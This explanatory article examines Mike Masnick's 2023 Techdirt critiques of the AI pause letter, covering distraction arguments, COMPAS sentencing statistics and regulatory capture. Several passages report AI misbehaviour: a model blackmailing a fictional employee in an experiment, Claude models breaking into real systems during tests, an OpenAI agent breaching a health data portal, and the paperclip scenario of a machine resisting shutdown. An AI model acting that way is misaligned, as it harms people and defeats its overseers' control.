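# Mike Masnick's response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

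## What did the pause letter ask for, and how did Mike Masnick come to answer it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by researchers, executives and public figures, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was OpenAI's newest large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. The Institute, a nonprofit active since 2014, campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology. Its main concern is existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future.

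Alarm over AI was already front-page news when Mike Masnick, founder and editor of the technology policy blog Techdirt, responded to it. He published a short post, *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, on 11 April 2023 and returned to the theme in late May. He complained that people who warn of a distant catastrophe neglect the damage that AI and automated decision systems already do, and that their fears tend to favour a few powerful companies. He wrote very little about the letter's demands, which go well beyond a pause.

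### The letter's argument and demands

The signatories argue that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and that a change of this size calls for careful planning, which they say nobody is doing. They describe the laboratories as caught up in an "out-of-control race" to build and release ever stronger "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control. A footnote cites twelve works for the claim about risk, but the claim about a race has no footnote. The works cited include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors criticised large language models.

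The signatories then asked four rhetorical questions. Should machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? Should people automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they "risk loss of control of our civilization"? The first two concern things that existing systems could already do in part, while the last two depend on systems that did not exist in 2023. The signatories grouped them because they wanted the same answer to all four, that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions alone. Developers should build powerful systems, they wrote, only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They also cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might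 become important "at some point", and replied that the point was "now".

The letter asked for a pause that was public and verifiable and included every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly filled this gap. It said that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure for that threshold.

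The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high bar given that, according to the letter, even the field's leaders could not predict what their models would do. Meanwhile, researchers would turn from building larger systems to making existing ones more accurate, transparent, trustworthy and easier to interpret.

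Alongside this technical work, the signatories wanted developers to help policymakers speed up the regulation of AI. They set out a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, which attach a traceable mark to a model's output so that people can tell real material from synthetic and follow leaked models
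- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions with the means to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that nobody could build all of this in six months, but it hoped a pause would help to "channel the political will" for the work that would take longer.

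The request was also narrower than its title might suggest. The signatories stated that they wanted a step back from the race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a pause on AI development in general. The Institute explained in the FAQ that research could continue and existing products could stay on the market, so a company could have kept using GPT-4 to screen job applicants. The call concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4.

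Masnick also uses the phrase "black box," but in a different sense. The signatories meant models whose inner workings nobody understands, including their makers. In his post, Masnick means a decision system whose inputs or reasoning are hidden from the people it affects, such as software that lengthens a criminal sentence on grounds the defendant never sees. A system can be a black box in his sense even if its makers understand it easily.

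A footnote in the letter lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it) and eugenics as precedents for stopping. In the FAQ, the Institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

### Dates and signatories

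The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio signed the same day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. By 31 March the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signers. The 1,800 figure is sometimes mistaken for the total. The Institute's copy of 5 May records 27,565 signatures, and the number later passed 30,000.

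The earliest lists of signatories are not fully reliable, because pranksters added the names of people who had never signed after someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. The Institute acknowledged this, tightened its checks, and said that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

The Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute invited them to sign. Bengio won the Turing Prize, computer science's highest honour, and Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Other prominent signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Some signatories were building AI themselves. Emad Mostaque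 ran Stability AI, which made a popular image generator, Connor Leahy ran the AI laboratory Conjecture, and three others were research scientists at Google's laboratory DeepMind. Nobody in the Institute's sample of prominent signatories is listed with an OpenAI affiliation.

Masnick described the alarm as "often oddly coming from AI’s biggest boosters". That description fits Mostaque, but it is much less accurate for Acemoglu, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, or the many professors further down the list who had no AI product to promote. Masnick was describing a mood in Silicon Valley, and the letter also had signatories from outside it.

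### Masnick and Techdirt

Masnick had been arguing about the internet for two decades before he took up the subject. He founded Techdirt in 1997 and has written nearly 50,000 posts for it, according to *Techdirt’s Mike Masnick*, a podcast page from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. He also founded the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank. The biography in Columbia World Projects' *Mike Masnick* (2018) cites a Harvard study which found that Techdirt drew more links than any other media source in the fight over SOPA, a US copyright bill. It also credits him with the term "Streisand effect", for attempts to suppress speech that end up drawing attention to it. His best-known proposal is the essay "Protocols, Not Platforms", which appears on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mike Masnick* page. It argues that online speech should run on open technical standards that anyone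 can build on, instead of inside a few companies' services. The essay helped to inspire the social network Bluesky, whose board he joined in August 2024, as The Desk's *Bluesky appoints Mike Masnick to board of directors* (2024) reported. Given this history, he was likely to ask who would end up in control under any plan for AI, and he did. People outside technology policy also sought his views on AI. In the summer of 2023, a chat group of about 100 directors, actors and screenwriters was asking him how to guard against it, according to the summary of a New York Times profile on the Benton Institute's *Kashmir Hill* page.

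### From a podcast to two posts

Masnick's answer began before the letter made the news, with a 47-minute Techdirt podcast episode released on 28 March, according to the listing in Metacast's *Sci-Fi & Silicon Valley* (2023). His guests were the writers Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders. According to Techdirt's *Sci-Fi & Silicon Valley*, the episode was about how science fiction can inspire real technology but can also lead people into "terrible assumptions" and harmful decisions. Newitz and Anders had recently started a series on the same theme for their own podcast. Its first episode, Our Opinions Are Correct's *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, covered the hype around AI and compared OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. They argued that technology executives mostly cite such books after the fact to justify their products.

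Recounting the conversation two weeks later, Masnick wrote that his guests thought an out-of-control AI destroying the world was about as likely as monsters coming down from the sky. He had defended the people worrying about AI as at least an improvement on the "move fast and break things" years, when the industry treated thinking about consequences as quaint or even harmful. He repeats that concession in the first half of the April post's title ("It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking...") but largely takes it back in the second half by asking why they do not talk about what has already gone wrong.

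The post is securely dated to 11 April 2023. That date appears in its original web address, which Pam (2023), in *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, copied to a mailing list within three weeks, along with the first half of the post. Masnick's authorship is also secure, because the writer recalls what he said on the Techdirt podcast and the first reader to comment thanks "Mike".

It is harder to tell whose ideas these were. Masnick introduced his objections with the words "as the podcast guests noted", so Newitz and Anders were at least part of the source, but a few paragraphs later he called them "the points I made above". He plainly held these views, whoever voiced them first, and he had been discussing them before the press picked up the letter.

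That history helps explain why so little of the letter appears in the post. The post, including its quotations, never uses the words "pause", "moratorium" or "GPT-4", or the Institute's name. Masnick presented the letter only through its critics. He first quoted a long passage from a reply by the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, whose paper the Institute had cited in support, and then an article from the news site Motherboard with comments by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. The Motherboard passage reproduces three of the letter's four questions. It omits the one about propaganda and untruth, which was the closest of the four to a harm already under way, so a reader who knew the letter only from Techdirt would have thought it less concerned with the present than it was.

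Masnick's own comments are about a group of people, whom he called "the AI doom and gloom set" and "doom and gloomers". In May he used the more common label "AI Doomers", a mostly hostile name for those who warn that AI may cause a catastrophe. Techdirt filed the April post under "ai", "doom and gloom", "existential risks" and "longtermism", the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. "Longtermism" appears in the passages he quoted but never in his own prose. He welcomed the critics' reply as "serious pushback" and thought it made some of his points "much more concretely", so he can fairly be counted as a supporter of its general argument. But that isn't enough to assume he agreed with every claim in it, such as its attack on longtermism as a "dangerous ideology".

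Three days later, a different writer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, attacked the letter directly in Techdirt. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she complained that it "lacked a clear argument or a trade-off analysis" and offered no evidence that advanced language models pose an unprecedented existential risk. Masnick edits the site, but these are Weiss-Blatt's arguments.

Masnick wrote his second post after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May that the United States needed a new agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" (Wheeler, 2023). The post, *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, appeared in Techdirt the following week. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors, and Masnick suspected that Altman wanted one against rivals who give their models away. Critics call such arrangements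 regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the established firms they are meant to restrain. The post does not mention the pause letter, but Masnick connected the two posts with the phrase "As I noted last month" and repeated his charge that people in AI dwell on "sci-fi dystopian futures" and overlook the damage that "screwed up algorithms" are doing today.

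## Why did he think the letter looked at the wrong harms?

Masnick was glad that technologists had started thinking about consequences, but he thought they were focusing on the wrong ones. In his April post for Techdirt, he objected that their warnings distracted from the harm algorithms already do, and that their scenarios never seemed to change. He also suspected some of them of selling the solution to the fear they spread.

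His evidence of present damage was brief. He wrote that black-box algorithms were "enhancing criminal sentences based on unknown inputs" and, in some countries, deciding who has a good social credit score. He added that none of the "doom and gloomers" seemed "all that interested in solving any of those". He was right that secret scoring is a problem, but he had much less support for his claim that people who fear a catastrophe ignore it.

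### How a secret score can affect a sentence

Masnick did not name a system, but the best-known one that fits his description is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program made by Northpointe. It estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Most defendants answer its questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10.

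A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, he argued that the score violated his right to due process, either because the secrecy of the COMPAS program kept him from challenging its validity or because the program took gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected the appeal for the state's Supreme Court, reasoning that the judge had also relied on other, independent factors.

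The decision was unanimous. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explained that it allows judges to consider a COMPAS score within certain limits, even though the program's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing. The court also required warnings to accompany the score. Some of these, listed on the blog of the legal technology company CloudNine, say that the maker keeps the weighting of factors secret and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

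The Loomis case is close to what Masnick described, although "unknown inputs" is not quite accurate. Defendants supply many of the inputs themselves, but they cannot see how much each answer counts.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a score is fair. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica had to file a public records request to get scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the following two years, counting any score above "low" as higher risk.

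| ProPublica's results for Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Received a higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| Received a higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Received a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. It argued that the unequal errors resulted naturally from applying one fair rule to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted the arithmetic but said it was "not the whole story".

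The two sides were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores, 805 did not reoffend, or 37%. For white defendants, the figure was 349 of 854, or 41%. These percentages, which matter to a judge who sees a high score, are close. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, which was 805 in 1,795 (45%) for Black defendants and 349 in 1,488 (23%) for white defendants.

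A group's false-positive rate is the share of its non-reoffenders who received a higher-risk score. It is the product of three numbers: the group's odds of reoffending, the number of wrong higher-risk scores for each right one, and the share of reoffenders who received a higher-risk score. This gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a high score is equally reliable for both, their false-positive rates can match only if a smaller share of reoffenders receive high scores in the group that reoffends more. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

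Other researchers were less persuaded. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. The gap in error rates therefore remains, and the dispute is over whether to call it bias.

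Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so ProPublica's figures provide little evidence about sentencing. The pause letter was also about a different kind of system from COMPAS. Halting the training of models beyond GPT-4 would have made no difference to Loomis.

### Do fears of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

The Future of Life Institute had answered Masnick's charge of indifference before he made it. Its FAQ of 31 March described discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power as "deeply concerning". The FAQ also said that the Institute had supported the EU's AI Act and the US Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading AI claims, and that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The Institute's account of its own record deserves some caution, but Masnick's "none" was too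 strong.

For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the environment. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but these people would have agreed with much of Masnick's post.

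A better version of the distraction argument concerns effects instead of motives. Warnings about extinction might use up attention and money even if the people giving them also care about other problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and shifts companies' messages and politicians' bills towards future systems, all of which distracts from present harms. The authors, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment boom. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, and pointed out that extra money could pay for work on both kinds of risk.

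Whether one concern crowds out another depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, points out that publicity for one field can also draw attention to a related one. He cites a review by Grunewald which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, but warns that the letter may not be the cause, because many other things happened that year. Some people outside the field of AI safety also saw no need to choose between the two concerns. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention", as VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

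*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the best direct test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The second experiment gave Masnick's view weak support, as these headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

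These findings are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence against Masnick, who was complaining about campaigners and the rules they ask for, because a survey of people reading headlines cannot show which bills a legislature would otherwise have passed. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

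### Static scenarios and paperclips

Masnick also objected that the doom scenarios "all seem… static". He acknowledged that people who worry about these scenarios admit they do not know exactly how things would go wrong. But he complained that they keep returning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which he thought had no bearing on reality.

The thought experiment imagines an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires resources, stops people from switching it off, and eventually uses up everything they need to live. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. As Häggström puts it, there is nothing inherently unintelligent about wanting to maximise paperclip production. The story also shows how a harmless goal might lead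 to dangerous behaviour even if the machine hates nobody, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with nearly any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

The argument does not depend on anyone building a paperclip factory, so the story's silliness does not rebut it. A critic has to reject one of the two ideas behind the argument, and Masnick's post does not engage with either. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon tried to reject one by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since the machine could understand human morality perfectly well without sharing it.

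Some of the scenarios also have nothing to do with paperclips. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the letter cites in its footnotes, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the harms of existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity without any runaway machine. Their paper connects the two concerns that Masnick set against each other. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute also cited a 2022 study in which researchers used a drug-design model to generate new biochemical weapons.

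Masnick was partly right. Häggström, who admires Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, concedes that it came out before the boom in generative AI. For readers who can't take the "cartoonish" paperclip story seriously, he recommends a later scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell.

### The researchers he relied on

Masnick quoted a statement that made a more detailed case than he did. It came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (Axbom, 2023), who wrote "Stochastic Parrots". They supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They thought the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

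They also disagreed with the letter about who is responsible. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It therefore calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

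Sasha Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection". She wanted developers to disclose more about their models' training data and capabilities, and she suggested laws on where and when people may use language models.

The claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated. Its signatories asked for watermarking, a response to synthetic media that the statement's authors endorsed. They also raised propaganda and lost jobs, and asked for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm. But the letter doesn't mention underpaid data workers or the use of people's work without permission. It also doesn't mention discrimination, so it leaves out Masnick's example of criminal sentencing.

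Arvind Narayanan had a better answer to this defence. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, he and his co-author Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI. They objected that the letter had picked the speculative version of each:

- On misinformation, the letter worried about floods of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that spreading false material was harder than making it, and they worried more about people trusting unreliable tools. The news site CNET had used one to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.
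- On labour, the letter asked about automating away all the jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
- On safety, the letter asked about losing control of civilisation. They warned that attackers could hijack AI assistants to steal personal data or shut down systems.

This is the most persuasive form of Masnick's complaint, because it holds even though the letter did mention such topics. Its weakness is that the speculative and present versions of a harm often have the same remedy, as when an audit could catch an unreliable tool as well as a dangerous one.

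Unlike Masnick, Narayanan called the worries about the future "valid long-term concerns". In the same tweet, which Techdirt reproduced, he objected that they were being "strategically deployed" to divert attention from present harms. Masnick printed these words without comment, although they fit poorly with his comparison with monsters from the sky.

That comparison is the closest the post comes to arguing that catastrophe is unlikely. One reader commented that the post ridiculed the worriers without explaining why they expected doom, and another called it "flippant and shallow". The distraction argument depends on the odds, because diverting some effort to an AI catastrophe would be reasonable, rather than a waste, if it had a substantial chance of happening.

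Narayanan and Kapoor did answer the question that Masnick skipped, though their reasons are open to dispute. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they expect progress to require real-world data that people can gather only slowly and at great cost, so they consider a sudden leap in capabilities very unlikely. They also doubt that future systems will be able or motivated to gain power in the physical world. By 2025 they were describing AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted.

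### Weiss-Blatt's harder line

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Techdirt's other critic of the letter, conceded much less to people worried about AI than Masnick did. In her essay of 14 April 2023, she compared "AI doomers" to doomsday cultists and gave a checklist for spotting a doomer, which included making up scenarios without evidence and having "watched/read too much sci-fi". She exempted Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, because he worried more about misinformation than about robots taking over.

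She and Masnick also objected for different reasons. He thought the alarm protected companies from scrutiny of what they were already doing. Her essay hardly mentions present harms and approvingly quotes a Meta employee's statement that leading AI providers take safety "very seriously".

The difference is clearer in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt's review of a documentary film, published on 2 April 2026. She accused the film-makers of giving doomers "disproportionate authority". She also attacked a claim about present harm, the journalist Karen Hao's warning that data centres could leave people short of drinking water. Nothing in Masnick's 2023 post commits him to either view.

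In one experiment, an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee, and the film presented this as something the model had learned by itself. Weiss-Blatt answered that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Her criticism is a fair warning against treating a staged scenario as a spontaneous one, but AI agents soon caused trouble outside staged scenarios too.

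### How distant was the "distant future"?

Masnick's headline places the feared harm in "The Distant Future", but many of the people he was criticising did not think it was so far off. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that it assumed AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible "sooner than many expected". Häggström wrote in 2024 that estimates of the time left before a critical breakthrough were usually decades as late as 2021 but were now often less than ten years. He proposed dropping the label "long-term" because it invites confusion. The people Masnick criticised may have been wrong about the timing, but he needed to argue that instead of assuming it in a headline.

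Events in 2026 made the phrase look worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In June, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

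Little more than three years after Masnick's post, AI agents were doing unauthorised damage that their developers had not intended. This was a real and current loss of control, but it was small in scale and a long way from the loss of civilisation raised in the letter. Human error made the Anthropic cases possible, the company found no attempt at concealment, and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the health data breach as minor.

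The incidents also partly confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 warning that language models connected to real systems could take harmful actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected hackers to cause the harm, but in the Anthropic cases the models did the hacking themselves while trying to complete the tasks their testers had set.

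## Why did he expect AI fears to hand power to a few companies?

Many critics of the pause letter complained about distraction, but the argument at the end of Masnick's April post was more his own. He expected alarm about AI to produce rules that would strengthen the very companies behind the problem. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A technology does harm, or people fear that it will.
2. The public demands that somebody act.
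3. Lawmakers put a few established companies in charge of handling the technology safely.
4. Everyone else, including users and small developers, ends up with less control than before.

In his Techdirt post, Masnick wrote that regulation of this kind "just hands the tools over" to a few "trustworthy" AI titans. He expected those companies to talk up the danger of letting the "riff raff" build their own AI. He had just quoted Arvind Narayanan's warning that hype about AI would lead companies to lock down their models even more. Masnick added an account of how that might happen, based on an earlier fight over privacy.

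### The privacy precedent

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained the personal information of nearly ninety million Facebook users without their knowledge. The scandal broke in 2018 and prompted loud calls to "do something" about privacy. Masnick complains that so many of the proposals were for Facebook to control people's data more tightly and "just be better about it". He wanted users to control the data themselves.

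A Facebook user might want to move her contacts to a rival social network. She can do so if she controls her data, but if the law makes Facebook the guardian of that data, the company can refuse the transfer and call the refusal privacy protection. This argument applies the idea behind Masnick's essay "Protocols, Not Platforms" to a scandal.

He named no law that had strengthened Facebook in this way, and he admitted that AI was "a little different" without explaining how. Giving everyone control is a much less complete answer for AI than for privacy, because a person who controls a powerful model might use it to attack somebody else, while a person who controls her own data mostly risks her own privacy.

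Masnick also suspected a sales pitch. He wrote that much of the gloom about AI resembled ghost stories from other industries that amount to "be scared… but we're selling the solution". He credited the observation to "many people" and did not say which companies he meant, but he named one six weeks later.

### Altman's licence and Google's memo

Sam Altman wanted his proposed agency to be able to grant and revoke licences, according to VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*. In his written testimony to the Senate, he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing the most capable models.

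Masnick read this testimony alongside a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote the memo, according to the Fortune (2023) article Masnick quoted. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and noted that they disagreed with it.

Sernau argued that open-source developers were overtaking both companies. In early March, someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Within weeks, outsiders had built improved versions. Sernau wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

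A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this possible. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. Retraining it means adjusting 16 million numbers. With LoRA, a developer leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin tables, of 4,000 by 2 and 2 by 4,000, whose product is added to the original as a correction. Those two tables hold only 16,000 numbers, a thousandth as many. Sernau thought the technique let almost anyone with an idea and a good laptop improve a model in an evening.

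This delighted Masnick, who recalled that a few years earlier people had assumed only Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had the data and computing power to lead in AI. In the second Techdirt post, he argued that a company without a natural moat has a good reason to want a legal one. Large firms that fear newcomers often welcome regulation, he wrote, because it burdens smaller rivals with "impossible to meet compliance costs". He quoted a passage about Mark Zuckerberg telling senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight, and added that cryptocurrency companies had asked for rules too.

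One reader disputed the cryptocurrency example, writing that those companies wanted "regulatory clarity" so they could claim they had not knowingly broken existing law. The reader considered this motive selfish too, but unrelated to keeping competitors out.

Masnick was not quite consistent about Altman's motives either. He called Altman "very smart and very thoughtful" and wondered whether he fully recognised the policy implications of his proposal, but ended by saying that the chief executives probably "really just want Congress to build them a moat". His argument doesn't depend on that accusation, since a licence could protect OpenAI whatever Altman intended.

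Masnick conceded that his scepticism did not mean "that there should be no rules at all". But he didn't say which rules he would accept, so the post is more useful as a warning about who asks for regulation than as a guide to writing it.

### When does a rule become a moat?

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 50% for one that takes in $10 million. The larger company may gain overall if the cost drives the smaller one out of business.

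Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, raised this worry at the time. He told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might lack the time or money for the legal process, and that licensing could be "immensely limiting" for open-source developers.

The example assumes that the small company has to pay, but Altman had proposed an exemption. GeekWire reported that he told the senators few companies could afford to train the most advanced models and that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He also asked them to preserve the "fire" of start-ups building their own models. He later added that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the government should leave models below the threshold alone, according to an article carried by the Mammoth Times. Under such a rule, the company with $10 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it trained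 a model above the threshold.

A company that did cross the threshold would already be spending heavily. If its training run cost $100 million, again an invented figure, the $5 million would add 5% to the bill, so the computing would be a far bigger obstacle than the licence. Masnick's argument is therefore strongest against a threshold that is low or vague, or one that stays fixed while training gets cheaper and more small developers reach it. He had some grounds for concern, because nobody had defined which models would count as "powerful", according to a passage he quoted.

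Sernau had predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance. They had not done so by December 2026, when the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models.

Much of the open-model work that impressed Sernau in 2023 had started from a model that Meta paid to train, so it was not purely the work of outsiders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the time that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, according to Techyes. Closed laboratories have kept a lead without a federal licensing law to protect them, which suggests that money and computing power can concentrate an industry even if regulators do nothing.

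### Who stood to gain from the letter?

The pause letter fits Masnick's account less well than Altman's testimony does. Its objection to letting "unelected tech leaders" make the decisions is close to Masnick's view. The pause would also have restricted the leading companies first, stopping OpenAI's next model while leaving smaller rivals free to catch up.

Licensing tends to protect the leading companies, while a pause tends to help the companies behind them. Masnick's April post treats the calls for regulation as one movement and overlooks this difference. The difference helps explain why a company might like one proposal and dislike the other, and it is consistent with the absence of OpenAI staff from the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories.

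Elon Musk offers the best evidence of a selfish motive, though Masnick had a different motive in mind. A reader of the April post pointed to a Business Insider report that Musk was pressing ahead with a generative AI project at Twitter after buying thousands of the processors used to train models. A six-month pause would have hurt his competitors far more than him. Emad Mostaque had a similar interest, but his company, Stability AI, was also known for releasing image models openly. He was much closer to the upstarts Masnick wanted to protect than to the large companies.

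Other parts of the letter do support Masnick. The laboratories were to help write their own safety protocols and advise policymakers on regulation, and large companies would probably have had the most staff to send to those meetings. Outside oversight of the protocols offers some protection against that influence. The proposed auditing and certification could also have imposed a fixed cost that hurts small firms, and the signatories said nothing about sparing them that cost.

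### Do the biggest companies spread the fear?

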